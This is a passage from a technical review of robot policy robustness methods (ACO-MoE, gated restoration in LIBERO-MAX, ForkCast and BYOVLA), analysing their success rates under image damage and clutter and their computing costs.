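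The mismatch cannot fully explain the lower scores, because the corrupted frames also contained the background and scored higher. Perhaps the corruption partly hides the background and a good restorer brings it back, making the image less like those the controller was trained on. The restorers' own errors could also lower the scores. Running the same four networks in front of the DreamerV3 trained on full scenes would separate these explanations.

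The comparison shows that a restorer has to produce the kind of image its controller was trained on, whatever the pixel error. It doesn't show that training on pixel error is itself the problem. The robot version of ACO-MoE is better evidence on that question, because Fang and colleagues trained it on image error alone and gave its full frames to a policy trained on full frames.

### Trials on a real arm

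The robot is a six-joint Piper arm with one fixed camera and one on the wrist. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 193 demonstrations of placing a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster, then froze it. They trained the restorer on frames from the same demonstrations, simulating the seven kinds of damage in software at widely varying strengths and leaving a tenth of the frames clean. The loss is the L1 pixel difference between the restored and clean images plus 0.05 times the difference between their Fourier transforms. A Fourier transform separates an image into coarse and fine patterns, and blur removes the fine ones, so the second term increases the loss for blurry repairs.

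Before moving the arm, they ran the comparison mentioned earlier, checking π0.5's predicted actions on clean, damaged and repaired versions of 256 held-out frames. At the suite's set strengths, damage shifted the predicted joint angles by an average of 0.63° from the clean-frame prediction, about as much as the policy's own random variation. Repair reduced the shift to 0.24°.

Five of the seven kinds of damage had very little effect on this policy, so a restorer had almost nothing to fix for them. Even at full strength, rain, snow, haze, noise and JPEG compression changed the error against the human demonstration by at most 8%. Motion blur raised the error by 15% at a fifth of full strength and by 134% at full strength, and the darkest setting raised it by 117%.

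This agrees with π0.5's tolerance of Gaussian noise on LIBERO-10, though Nora's results on LIBERO-Plus show that other policies can be far more sensitive. The noise here is also moderate, with a standard deviation of at most 25 on a 255-point brightness scale. And comparing single predictions can't show whether small errors build up over an episode.

The closed-loop trials therefore focused on blur and darkness. An operator judged whether each attempt succeeded, which is fairly unambiguous when the task is to put a cube in a box.

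| Condition | Cube in box, without / with repair | Cup on coaster, without / with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 20/20, 20/20 | 20/20, 20/20 |
| Injected motion blur, strength 0.6 | 1/20, 19/20 | 2/20, 16/20 |
| Dimmed room with added noise | 0/20, 18/20 | 0/20, 15/20 |
| Software low light, strength 0.9 | 10/10, 10/10 | 8/10, 10/10 |
| Switching damage | 10/10, 10/10 | not run |

Across both tasks, repair raised success from 3/40 to 35/40 under blur and from 0/40 to 33/40 in the dimmed room, recovering 86% and 83% of the lost successes. With 40 attempts per condition, these gains are too large to be chance.

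The joint recordings show how the unrepaired policy failed. Under blur of strength 0.6, which smears each point over about 45 pixels of a frame 168 pixels high, the gripper reached the object but did not close on it properly, and it opened and closed 4 to 13 times per run. This looks like a slightly wrong plan that never gets corrected. Under stronger blur, the gripper never opened at all. In the dimmed room, the arm hardly moved towards the objects.

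Success on clean input stayed at 40/40 with repair switched on. That result could still come from a true rate of about 93%, but repair changed the predicted joint angles on clean frames by only 0.015°, so hidden harm is unlikely. The corrective design and the clean frames in the training data probably explain much of this. The router also sent clean images to one particular expert, so the network in effect has a built-in test for whether an image is damaged. Under the software damage, the router's choices were consistent in 11,687 of 11,688 decisions.

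The trial with switching damage gives less support to the project's main idea. The damage alternated between blur, noise and low light, and the policy succeeded in all ten attempts without any repair. The changes were slower than in the simulated suite, and the blur was somewhat weaker than in the trials where the policy failed. Still, the robot results give no evidence that switching is harder for π0.5 than constant damage.

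Only one robot experiment tests whether favouring the task region helps. Fang and colleagues trained a smaller restorer with pixel errors on the gripper and task objects counting five times as much as errors elsewhere. At blur strength 0.8 on the cup task, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with this restorer and in none of 10 without repair. With a restorer of the same size trained without the weighting, it succeeded in 8 of 10. If the weighting made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still arise by chance about one time in four. In the fixed camera's image, the weighting cut the squared pixel error by about 22% in the task region and also by about 15% outside it, even though errors there counted less in training.

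Together with the simulated comparison, this result answers most of the objection to pixel-trained restorers. Such a restorer rescued a policy that had failed almost completely, and emphasising the task added little, if anything. It helped that the restorer's output matched the full scenes π0.5 had learned from, and that the blur was bad enough for even an imperfect repair to be a large improvement.

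### What the repair costs in time

Repairing both camera images takes 1.3 ms on an RTX 5000 Ada, a workstation GPU, with half-precision arithmetic and one active expert. That is about 1% of the time π0.5 needs for a prediction. On the robot's computer, the restorer takes 2.4 to 2.6 ms, and the whole image pipeline takes the 5.5 to 9.7 ms reported earlier. That pipeline includes the software that damages the images, which a working robot wouldn't run, so the overhead in actual use would be smaller.

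The simulation version was slower than the robot version, at 20.5 ms per frame on an RTX 5090, although it is a smaller network working on smaller images. Most of the difference probably comes from several speed optimisations that the robot version used and that Fang and colleagues do not mention for the simulated one. FTR needed 73.5 ms for the same step, mostly for segmentation and tracking, so it could not process every frame from a 20 Hz camera.

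The robot version of ACO-MoE is several times faster than CRT, and fast enough for a policy that uses every frame.

### Damage outside the training set

The blur in the robot trials came from the same software that generated the restorer's training images. That software smears the whole frame in one direction and picks a new direction for every frame. Real motion blur depends on how the camera or object moves. When the arm swings, the wrist camera's image blurs, with close objects blurring more than distant ones, while the fixed camera's image stays sharp except around the arm. The trials applied the same type and strength of blur to both cameras, so they did not test this pattern.

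The dimmed room is a better test because the darkness was real. The fixed camera's average brightness fell from about 128 to between 15 and 19, or roughly 13% of normal. Brightness in training never went below 20%, so the restorer was working somewhat beyond its training range. But the noise on the dim-room images was artificial and of the same type as in training. Fang and colleagues report no trials in the dim room without added noise, so it is unclear how the restorer handles the grain a camera produces in poor light, or whether π0.5 would have needed help without the added noise.

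Video compression gives a small, direct measure of the gap between simulated and real image damage. A restorer trained on JPEG damage barely changed frames that had gone through real streaming compression, reducing squared pixel error by about 15% at the lowest bitrate. This mattered little here, because π0.5 works on downscaled images, so the loss from compression was already mild.

In simulation, Fang and colleagues tested ACO-MoE on six kinds of image damage absent from training and report average returns between 536 and 744, or 70% to 97% of the clean score. They do not report scores without repair for these conditions, so it is unclear how much ACO-MoE helped. Shadows or shifted colours may have done little harm even without repair. The lowest average was for defocus blur, where the return for a hopping robot whose task is to stand upright dropped from 948 on clean frames to 325 even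 with repair.

Both robot tasks used the same kinds of object and setting as the demonstrations that trained the restorer so, as with CRT, it is impossible to tell how much of the repair depends on the restorer having seen this table before. The most informative next trial would be an unfamiliar object under heavy blur, followed by dirt on the lens, which Fang and colleagues leave to future work.

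## Deciding when to intervene: gated restoration in LIBERO-MAX, and ForkCast

ACO-MoE left clean images almost unchanged, so a robot could run it on every frame. Other remedies do more harm on clean images. CRT lowered SmolVLA's score by 10 or 11 points, so Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggested running it only when a detector finds damage. Zhang and colleagues tested a gate of that kind on LIBERO-MAX, a benchmark in which the damage begins partway through the task.

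### Two runs with the same beginning

LIBERO-MAX contains 8,000 cases, and a policy attempts each one twice. In the first run, called Base, nothing changes during the task, and the simulator records every action. The second run, called Dynamic, starts from the same state and replays those actions until the gripper first comes within 18 cm of a chosen object. The simulator then introduces one event, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or adding sensor noise. The policy has to finish the task with this change in place until the end of the run.

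Without the replay, two runs could differ before the event. A policy may approach a bowl from the left in one run and from the right in the next, and one approach may be easier to complete. The replay makes the first part of both runs identical, so a difference in outcome comes from the event and what follows it. If the gripper never gets close enough to trigger the event, the case still counts towards the score.

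Base scenes are not always clean, because Zhang and colleagues built the cases from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, two altered versions of LIBERO. Many scenes already contain an unfamiliar texture, viewpoint or object position, and some have damaged images from the first frame.

Events lowered the success rates of all fourteen policies tested, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points on average. The table gives the change in points for three events that alter the image without moving any object. Each figure is based on 1,000 pairs of runs.

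| Policy | Sensor noise | Camera shift | Lighting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | −22.3 | −23.9 | +0.2 |
| X-VLA | −30.0 | −55.9 | +0.7 |
| Fast-WAM | −43.1 | −28.1 | −3.6 |
| DiT4DiT | −67.9 | −31.5 | −7.6 |
| HiMem-WAM | −27.5 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

The sensor-noise event adds noise and also covers part of the image. It cut the success rate of Fast-WAM, which learned to predict video and actions together from clean demonstrations, from 43.4% (434 successes) to 0.3% (3 successes). The lighting change did little harm, but it was probably too mild to show how much poor lighting can matter, since π0.5 failed every attempt in Fang and colleagues' dimmed room.

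A restorer would not help with the camera shift, because the shifted camera records the scene accurately. X-VLA cannot work from the new view. When Zhang and colleagues moved the camera before the run began, X-VLA's success rate fell from 68.2% to 1.3%, and π0.5's fell from 79.5% to 51.3%.

### A simple filter and its gate

For the restoration study, Zhang and colleagues selected 300 sensor-noise cases and one policy, X-VLA, which executes 30 actions per replan. In half the cases, the noise has a standard deviation of 24 on the 255-point brightness scale and 8% of the image is covered. In the other half, the standard deviation is 36 and 16% is covered. X-VLA ran every case under three strategies, with no restoration, with restoration at every replan, and with restoration only when a gate flagged the image. Each strategy had a Base and a Dynamic run per case, for a total of 1,800 runs.

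The restorer consists of two standard image operations and needs no training. Telea inpainting fills a hole from its edge inwards, estimating each missing pixel from known pixels within a radius of 3. A bilateral filter then replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In the filter's usual form, with the settings used here, a neighbour's weight is

weight = exp(−distance² / (2 × 2²)) × exp(−colour difference² / (2 × 45²))

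A neighbour one pixel away that differs by 20 in colour gets a weight of 0.80, while one that differs by 150 gets 0.003. The filter therefore averages out grain but leaves a strong edge, such as the side of a dark block on a pale table, mostly intact. At the heavier setting, noise alone often makes neighbouring pixels differ by more than 45, so the filter will keep some of the noise as if it were edges.

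Neither operation can redraw an object that a patch covers completely. But they also can't have memorised the test scenes, as both CRT and ACO-MoE may have done.

At each replan, the gate checks the fixed and wrist camera images separately. It estimates noise from fine pixel-to-pixel variation in the green channel. To find covered areas, it searches for connected patches of almost pure black that nearly fill a rectangle. It flags an image if the estimated noise is at least 12 on the 255-point scale or if the patches cover at least 3.5% of the image, and passes any other image to the policy unchanged. The gate discards the patches if they seem to cover more than 30% of the image, which presumably keeps it from treating a dark scene as a fault. However, it would also miss a lens that was half blacked out, unless the image was noisy too.

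The gate receives no signal that an event has happened. Zhang and colleagues fixed its thresholds before the main test, but the rectangle test looks tailored to the patches this event adds.

### Reading the result

| Strategy | Base | Dynamic | Gap | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 66.7% | 40.7% | 26.0 | – |
| Always on | 68.3% | 47.3% | 21.0 | 5.0 |
| Gated | 67.0% | 47.7% | 19.3 | 6.7 |

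After the noise began, success was 7.0 points higher with gated restoration (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 11.3). The gain was 7.3 points at the milder setting and 6.7 at the heavier one.

Sensor noise changes only the image, so a perfect restorer would make each Dynamic run repeat its Base run. The remaining 19.3-point gap therefore measures how far this filter is from perfect. The filter recovered about 27% of the loss, much less than the trained restorers did in their best conditions, though the policy and the image damage were different.

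Gap closure, the measure in the last column, is the amount by which a remedy narrows the difference between the two runs:

gap closure = (Base − Dynamic without the remedy) − (Base − Dynamic with the remedy)

This equals the gain in Dynamic minus the gain in Base, so a remedy can score well by making Base worse. Suppose a policy solves 80 of 100 cases without the event and 50 with it. A remedy that raises the 50 to 60 and leaves the 80 unchanged closes the gap by 10. A remedy that leaves the 50 unchanged and lowers the 80 to 60, perhaps because it smears every image, closes the gap by 20, even though it solves no new cases and adds 20 failures.

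Gap closure also penalises a remedy that helps in both conditions. Always-on restoration scored 5.0 and gated restoration 6.7, yet the always-on version succeeded in 347 of its 600 runs and the gated version in 344. The always-on version ranks lower mainly because it did slightly better in Base. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the Base and Dynamic changes separately, and those are the figures to compare.

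### When the gate is wrong

A gate can err by restoring a good image (a false alarm) or passing a bad one (a miss). Here, false alarms did almost no harm. The gate fired on 1.43% of replans in the Base runs, and Base success changed by +0.3 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 1.7. Even the always-on version, which filtered every clean image, did not lower Base success, because the filter is mild enough not to disrupt X-VLA.

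The gate flagged every new replan after the event, but it may have missed other damage. LIBERO-Plus has a category of sensor-noise cases and LIBERO-PRO has one for visual noise and glare, and both damage the images from the start. If the study sampled evenly from the categories of each source, as the full benchmark does, about 39 of the 300 cases belong to these two. A gate that caught all of them should have flagged far more than 1.43% of Base replans. Glare, for example, would pass both tests because it produces neither fine grain nor black rectangles.

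Restoration can also do harm even when the gate fires correctly. With the gated filter, X-VLA solved 33 cases that it had failed under noise, but it failed 12 of the 122 that it had previously solved. Because the gate rarely fired before the event, the arm had usually made the same approach with and without the remedy, so the filter itself probably caused most of those 12 failures, and a better gate would not prevent those.

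A gate's value depends mainly on how much its remedy harms clean images. Suppose one episode in ten is damaged, and a restorer raises success by 10 points on damaged episodes but lowers it by 10 on clean ones. Running it all the time lowers average success by 8 points (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10). With a gate that catches 95% of the damaged episodes and fires falsely on 2% of the clean ones, average success rises by about 0.8 points. If the restorer did no harm to clean images, running it all the time would raise average success by 1 point, and the gate would reduce that gain to 0.95 points.

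X-VLA's filter is close to the harmless case. After the event, the gated version's success rate was 0.3 points higher than the always-on version's (interval −3.3 to 4.0), so the study gives no evidence that the gate improved success. The gate did save a little time in Base, where processing both images took 9.1 ms per replan, compared with 14.6 ms when restoration was always on. Both versions took about 49 ms once there were patches to fill. A gate should matter more for a remedy with larger drawbacks, such as the policy updates in SALT, which Lee and colleagues start only when the policy's internal features change by more than they do in normal runs.

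### Comparing predicted outcomes instead

An image-quality gate will not flag an obstacle blocking the target if the image is sharp. *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted outcomes instead of testing for image damage. After each executed chunk, it predicts what would happen both if the frozen policy carried on and if the robot tried a repair, then executes whichever option is predicted to advance the task most.

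There are at most three candidates:

- COMMIT executes the policy's current action chunk.
- REOBSERVE moves the robot's head camera to a better view of the target and executes the chunk that the policy predicts from there.
- REPLAN ignores the policy for a moment. A motion planner moves the gripper to the target's estimated position and closes it, after which the policy resumes control.

The robot has to look around before it can build the repairs. In simulation, the camera moves through 21 preset views, shifted by up to 8 cm to either side and rotated by up to 24°. A detector finds the named object in each view, and a segmentation model marks its pixels. From the views that show enough of the object, ForkCast picks the one where it is closest to the centre. A depth model turns the marked pixels into a position in space for the motion planner. The robot does this search before every decision,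 including those that end in COMMIT.

ForkCast makes its prediction with a world model, a network that estimates what a camera would record after a given sequence of movements. It uses an adapted version of V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts numerical features of future images instead of the pixels. The model takes the last 16 sampled head-camera frames, the planned arm movement and any camera offset, and predicts 64 control steps ahead in eight stages. A small network then converts the final features into a progress score. ForkCast scores all three candidates at the same future moment and chooses COMMIT in a tie. Because it only compares candidates from the same starting point, it needs no threshold like the noise level of 12 in LIBERO-MAX's gate.

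Wen and colleagues trained both networks on branches, for which they returned the simulator to the same state and executed each candidate in turn. For most tasks, the true progress of a branch is

progress = 1 − d / d_ref, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where d is the object's distance from its goal and d_ref is the largest such distance among the branches at the first stage. If d_ref is 40 cm, a branch that leaves the cup 10 cm from its mat has a progress of 0.75.

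This label does not reflect anything that happens before the object moves. A gripper about to grasp the cup and one about to miss it both leave the cup where it was, so both get the same value. In 14 of 30 recorded decisions, all candidates had made equal progress, mostly for this reason. In the other 16, ForkCast selected the best candidate 12 times, compared with 6 for a random choice.

### Results with a hidden target

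The simulated tests used five tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, and a frozen π0.5 that Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task. For the occlusion test, they put a thin pillar between the head camera and the target, placed so the side views could still show the target. In a separate test, the target slipped 4 cm early in the episode. The table gives successes out of 30 episodes.

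| Strategy | No disturbance | Hidden target | Slipped target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen π0.5 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| REOBSERVE on a fixed schedule | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| REPLAN on a fixed schedule | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| ForkCast | 23 | 8 | 10 |
| Best candidate in hindsight | 25 | 8 | 11 |

The pillar reduced the frozen policy's successes by 11, and ForkCast recovered 3, raising success from 16.7% to 26.7%. A gain of three episodes out of 30 could easily be luck. Wen and colleagues also placed the same ForkCast, without retraining, in front of two other frozen policies, RDT and XR-0. Under occlusion, RDT rose from 2 successes to 4, and XR-0 from 0 to 4. The three policies together rose from 7 to 16 successes out of 90, which is better evidence of a real, though still small, effect.

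The selector in the bottom row could try every candidate in the simulator and keep the one that made the most actual progress, yet it also had only 8 successes with the target hidden. Better predictions would therefore not have helped by this measure, and the limit seems to be the repairs themselves. REOBSERVE gives the policy an image from an unfamiliar angle, and LIBERO-MAX showed how badly π0.5 can perform with such images. Changing the view unnecessarily can also do serious harm. The scheduled version of REOBSERVE lost 5 of the 16 successes in undisturbed episodes, a loss that ForkCast avoided.

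It also gained 7 successes with no disturbance. Scheduled REPLAN alone gained 5, so a scripted grasp succeeding where π0.5's had failed probably accounts for much of the improvement. This is useful but has little to do with degraded images.

The world model does need to account for the camera. When it was retrained without the camera offset, success with the target hidden fell back to 5 out of 30, the same as with no remedy. Even in the full system, its predictions are weak. On held-out states, the predicted difference between two candidates had a cosine similarity of only 0.025 with the real difference, where 1 would mean both pointed in the same direction.

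Every step also depends on the detector. If it marks the wrong cup, REOBSERVE centres that cup and REPLAN reaches for it, and only the progress score could reject these moves. Wen and colleagues did not test ForkCast on blur, noise or a dirty lens. Changing the view would probably do little for a dirty lens, and blur or noise would degrade the images that the detector, depth model and world model use.

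On a physical two-armed robot, ForkCast improved success in all four settings, with 30 trials per method in each. The settings were moving a sponge and inserting a can, each with and without something blocking the view. This was an easier test than the simulated one because the demonstrations used to fine-tune π0.5 included a few from other viewpoints, and Wen and colleagues first adapted ForkCast on 360 real branches recorded in the same four settings.

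### Seconds per decision

ForkCast takes 1.44 seconds to compute one decision on an RTX 6000 Ada workstation GPU, including 1.36 seconds for the world model. It evaluates the candidates one after another, so processing them together might be faster. A simulated episode lasts up to 240 steps, and ForkCast decides at step 64 and then every 32 steps if it keeps choosing COMMIT. A full-length episode in which it never intervenes therefore requires six decisions, or nearly 9 seconds of computing.

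The 1.44 seconds exclude the detector, the depth model, the motion planner, the extra call to the policy and all camera movement. On the physical robot, turning the head takes less than a second, but raising the camera by 10 cm takes about 5 seconds. The robot must try the raised view before scoring the candidates, and it returns to its original height if it selects COMMIT or REPLAN. If lowering takes as long as raising, deciding to carry on as before takes more than ten seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a sponge on a table, but not for a moving target.

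## Editing out irrelevant regions: BYOVLA

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, first posted in October 2024) introduces BYOVLA (Bring Your Own VLA), which paints clutter out of the camera image. Restoring the image would leave a cluttered table in the policy's view, as would moving the camera, which is ForkCast's approach. BYOVLA is designed to work with any frozen policy. It uses only the actions that the policy predicts for a given image, so it needs no retraining or access to the policy's weights.

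### From a list of names to an edited image

At the start of an episode, BYOVLA sends the first camera image and the instruction to GPT-4o, OpenAI's vision-language model. It prompts the model to list irrelevant objects and, separately, irrelevant backgrounds such as a wall or a worktop, using one or two words for each item. The prompt includes five worked examples, all from the toy kitchen where Hancock and colleagues ran their tests.

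Next, Grounded-SAM2, a segmentation model that finds objects from a text description, marks the pixels of each named object. It repeats this at every step of the episode. GPT-4o runs only once, because nothing in these scenes moves unless the robot moves it.

BYOVLA tests how strongly each listed region affects the policy's output and edits only the regions with a large effect. It limits its edits because the software that fills a hole in an image leaves small errors, and each edit makes the image less like those the policy was trained on.

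If an object fails the test, BYOVLA uses an image editor called Inpaint Anything to erase it and fill the gap with plausible background. If a background region fails, BYOVLA gives it a random neutral colour, then repeats the test on the recoloured image and keeps trying colours until the policy's reaction is small enough. This ensures that the policy's actions are not very sensitive to the recoloured region, but the actions may still be wrong.

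### Measuring how the policy reacts

To test an object, BYOVLA blurs only that object's pixels and asks the policy for new action chunks. It then compares them with the chunks for the original image:

sensitivity = (1 / KT) × Σ_k Σ_t √(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)

K is the number of chunks sampled from each version of the image, and T is the number of actions in a chunk. Δx, Δy and Δz are the differences between the two predicted hand movements for the same sample and step. Hancock and colleagues compare the resulting average distance with a threshold of 2 mm for objects. For backgrounds, they use a threshold of 1 mm and add random noise instead of blur, because blurring a wall barely changed the predicted movements.

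In one BYOVLA test scene, the robot must put a carrot on a yellow plate, with an orange, a blue towel, a knife, a green cup and a donut nearby. Suppose that blurring the orange shifts the first predicted movement by 2 mm sideways, 1 mm forwards and 2 mm down, a distance of 3 mm. If the next two movements shift by 2 mm and 4 mm, the average is 3 mm, so BYOVLA erases the orange. If blurring the cup shifts the three movements by 0.5, 1.0 and 0.6 mm, the average is 0.7 mm, so BYOVLA leaves the cup in the image.

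These distances are invented, but the outcome matches a recorded trial. In that trial, BYOVLA erased the orange, towel and donut but left the knife and cup, and the robot put the carrot on the plate. In another trial, a version that skipped the test erased all five objects, and the robot failed.

To choose the object threshold, Hancock and colleagues first ran the test on the opening images of 60 scenes from BridgeData V2, a public collection of robot demonstrations. They took the score that three quarters of the irrelevant objects fell below, which was about 5 mm. After a few trial runs in their own kitchen, they lowered the threshold to 2 mm. In an earlier version of the paper, they used 50 scenes and got 4 mm, but still settled on 2 mm. The trial runs therefore seem to have influenced the final value more than the BridgeData V2 scenes did, and anyone using BYOVLA in a different kitchen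 would probably have to repeat those runs.

The formula has a weight for each of the seven numbers in an action, but Hancock and colleagues set the weights for rotation and for opening or closing the gripper to zero, reasoning that these matter little when the arm starts directly above the object. Yet closing the gripper too early was one of the two most common failures in their trials. The test will not detect a distractor that makes the policy close the gripper too soon but hardly changes where the hand goes.

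The other weakness is that a region with no influence still scores above zero if the policy chooses actions partly at random, as one of the two tested policies does, because two chunks sampled from the same image already differ. If the samples scatter by about 0.9 mm along each axis, the average distance between them is 2 mm, unless the paired samples share the same random numbers. Sampling more chunks wouldn't lower this distance, because the formula averages the distances. Averaging the movements first and then measuring the distance between the two averages would lower it.

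### Trials in a toy kitchen

The tests used a WidowX arm in a toy kitchen like those in BridgeData V2. The two policies, both from 2024, were Octo-Base (93 million parameters) and OpenVLA (7 billion). Octo samples its actions at random and predicts a few at a time, while OpenVLA predicts one at a time and always gives the same action for the same image. Hancock and colleagues ran 30 trials per method for Octo with distracting objects and 15 per method in the other tests.

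Octo put the carrot on the plate in 67% of trials without distractors. Hancock and colleagues write that adding five distractor objects lowered this by 40%. They must mean 40 percentage points, to about 27%, because no other reading fits the 20% to 40% range of improvements they report overall. With BYOVLA, Octo returned to its success rate without distractors. That is roughly 20 successes in 30 trials, compared with 8 without BYOVLA, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When they changed the kitchen tiles to yellow, BYOVLA raised Octo's success rate by about 25 points, or roughly four trials in 15.

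OpenVLA had to put an aubergine in a pot, and it always succeeded without distractions. Its scene was more cluttered, with three silver lids, olive oil, black pepper, grapes and a pink plate, and the background distraction was brown bricks in place of white tiles. Distractions lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA restored 20 to 25 of them. With 15 trials per method, that is only three or four extra successes, which could be due to chance. Hancock and colleagues say on their project page that BYOVLA helps OpenVLA reach its clean success rate, but they state in the paper that it does not.

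Hancock and colleagues also compared BYOVLA with two simpler ways of choosing what to erase, one of which erases everything GPT-4o lists. With Octo, this failed to restore the clean success rate. They attribute the failure to the training data, BridgeData V2, whose scenes often contain stray objects. An unnaturally empty, partly repainted table may therefore resemble that data less than a cluttered one does. With OpenVLA, erasing everything on the list worked about as well as BYOVLA, so the evidence for the sensitivity test comes from Octo.

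The other alternative used GradCAM, which estimates the parts of an image that influence a network by using the network's attention weights and their gradients. These were taken from the middle of Octo's network, and only the highest-scoring quarter of the resulting map was kept. GradCAM missed most of the distractors that affected Octo, and Octo's success rate stayed below its rate without distractors. GradCAM also needs access to the network's internals, which BYOVLA doesn't.

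With Octo, running the sensitivity test throughout the episode instead of only at the start did not improve results further. Neither did varying the blur strength and sampling one chunk from each blurred image. Hancock and colleagues think this is because the scenes were static and the tasks simple.

These results cover very few scenes. Between trials, the camera and distractors stayed in place and the target moved by only 1 to 3 cm. Thirty trials therefore give a reliable result for one arrangement of five objects, but they don't measure how often BYOVLA would help with others. Hancock and colleagues also chose realistic distractors that weakened the policies, so the average benefit in ordinary kitchens is probably smaller.

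### When BYOVLA misreads the scene

The worst mistake GPT-4o could make is to list an object the task needs, and the sensitivity test would not catch it. If GPT-4o listed the carrot, blurring it would probably change the arm's movements a great deal, because the policy is directing the arm toward it. The carrot would then score above the threshold, and BYOVLA would erase it.

Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, object that BYOVLA protects the target only probabilistically. They treat the threshold as a second safeguard that would also have to fail. But the threshold hardly protects an object the robot is about to grasp, though it gives more protection to one the robot needs later. While the arm is reaching for the carrot, the policy may depend little on the plate, so the plate could score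 below 2 mm and be left unedited despite GPT-4o's mistake.

The same timing can leave a harmful distractor in place. An object beside the plate may not affect the policy until the robot has picked up the carrot, so a test on the first image would miss it.

Hancock and colleagues report the opposite mistake, in which GPT-4o often failed to list all the irrelevant objects in OpenVLA's scene, particularly the lids on the stove. BYOVLA can't edit what GPT-4o doesn't list, and they think this contributed to OpenVLA's incomplete recovery. A lid next to a pot could reasonably be considered relevant, though. Newer vision-language models would probably make fewer such mistakes, and Hancock and colleagues designed BYOVLA with replaceable components.

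Segmentation can also fail. GPT-4o names the objects, and Grounded-SAM2, which was trained separately, has to find them. In one example from the carrot task, GPT-4o listed a "blue mat" and a "spatula", although the scene contained a blue towel and a knife. If Grounded-SAM2 can't match a name to anything with at least 0.4 confidence, the object stays in the image. If it finds the object in one frame and loses it in the next, a distractor could vanish and reappear while the arm is moving. Hancock and colleagues do not report how often either happened.

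An inaccurate mask can also damage the target. BYOVLA enlarges each mask slightly before erasing an object to avoid leaving a visible rim. When a distractor touches the carrot, the enlarged mask may also cover part of the carrot.

Even with a correct mask, the editor has to make up what lies behind the object. Hancock and colleagues blame this made-up content for Octo's failures when everything listed was erased, and Song and colleagues later found that a more thorough clutter remover did worse than no remedy on a carrot task. BYOVLA limits this damage partly by leaving some clutter in the image. However, a threshold set too high leaves harmful objects in place, and one set too low brings back over-editing.

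### What the edits cost in time

The GPT-4o call takes under three seconds and costs less than a cent. With Octo on an RTX 4090, the rest of the process takes about 2 seconds when there are five objects to test. The arm therefore waits up to about 5 seconds before its first movement.

Those 2 seconds cover segmentation, the sensitivity test and the editing. The test takes longer when more regions are listed. With five objects and K = 5, Octo has to produce 30 chunks, five for the original image and five for each blurred one. Octo makes about 13 predictions per second, so producing them one at a time would take 2.3 seconds. That is longer than the whole process took, so Hancock and colleagues presumably computed several together. OpenVLA needs only one prediction per image because its output isn't random, but it makes only about six per second. Testing seven objects takes eight predictions,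 or about 1.3 seconds.

If BYOVLA runs the test only at the start, later steps should take less than 2 seconds because they need segmentation and editing but no extra predictions. Repeating the test at every replan would take the full 2 seconds each time. In the cycle Lee and colleagues used, 25 actions last 833 ms, so an arm that stopped for each test would stand still more than two thirds of the time. Hancock and colleagues expect repeated testing to be useful when people or objects move during the task, but long pauses also do the most harm then.

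In *RobustVLA* (2025), published at ICLR 2026 as *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues report that their fine-tuned policy, also called RobustVLA, runs 50.6 times faster than BYOVLA. They trained it to give the same actions for damaged and undamaged inputs, and to tolerate small errors in the actions themselves. It needs about 11 seconds of computing per episode, so the ratio implies more than nine minutes for BYOVLA.

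The ratio reflects how much BYOVLA slows a policy down, because RobustVLA is about as fast as π0, the policy it is built on. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the many predictions in the sensitivity test and to repeated calls to external language models. But Hancock and colleagues call GPT-4o only once per episode and, by default, run the sensitivity test only once too. At 2 seconds per run, nine minutes would be enough for about 270 runs of the process. Guo and colleagues used the official BYOVLA code, but their figure looks more like the time needed to repeat the whole process throughout an episode. A single test at the start should take much less computing, though segmentation and editing at every step would still make BYOVLA slower than RobustVLA.

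### Clutter removal on a damaged image

BYOVLA edits only regions that GPT-4o labels irrelevant, so it leaves the carrot's pixels unchanged. If the whole image is blurred, the policy still receives a blurred carrot, even if BYOVLA edits the background perfectly.

Guo and colleagues tested BYOVLA on damaged images and clutter, using the simulated LIBERO tasks. The table shows success rates (%) for π0 and OpenVLA without a remedy, with BYOVLA, and after RobustVLA training.

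| Change to the image or scene | π0 | π0 + BYOVLA | π0, RobustVLA | OpenVLA | OpenVLA + BYOVLA | OpenVLA, RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 51.4 | 58.7 | 93.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 60.9 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 43.1 | 93.8 | 21.6 | 25.1 | 68.9 |
| Blur | 93.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 59.3 | 66.1 | 80.9 |
| Colour changes | 61.7 | 54.2 | 69.5 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 38.1 |
| Rotated image | 73.3 | 77.7 | 94.4 | 22.3 | 26.3 | 26.6 |
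| Shifted image | 74.6 | 70.4 | 92.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| Lighting changes | 94.3 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 64.9 |

Neither remedy did much harm on undamaged images, where π0 succeeded in 96.0% of episodes by itself, 95.2% with BYOVLA and 95.5% after RobustVLA training. Across the six kinds of image damage, BYOVLA raised π0's average success rate by 4.0 percentage points and RobustVLA by 27.4. However, RobustVLA's training probably included most of these kinds of damage, while BYOVLA was not prepared for any of them.

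The test provides little evidence of how well BYOVLA works in its intended use. Guo and colleagues added three irrelevant objects near the target or the goal, which lowered π0's success by only 2.9 points, so there was almost no loss to recover. BYOVLA raised OpenVLA's success by 0.4 points in the same test, far less than the gains of 20 to 25 points in Hancock and colleagues' kitchen. Guo and colleagues don't list OpenVLA's clean score alongside these results, so it is unclear whether the objects lowered its success.

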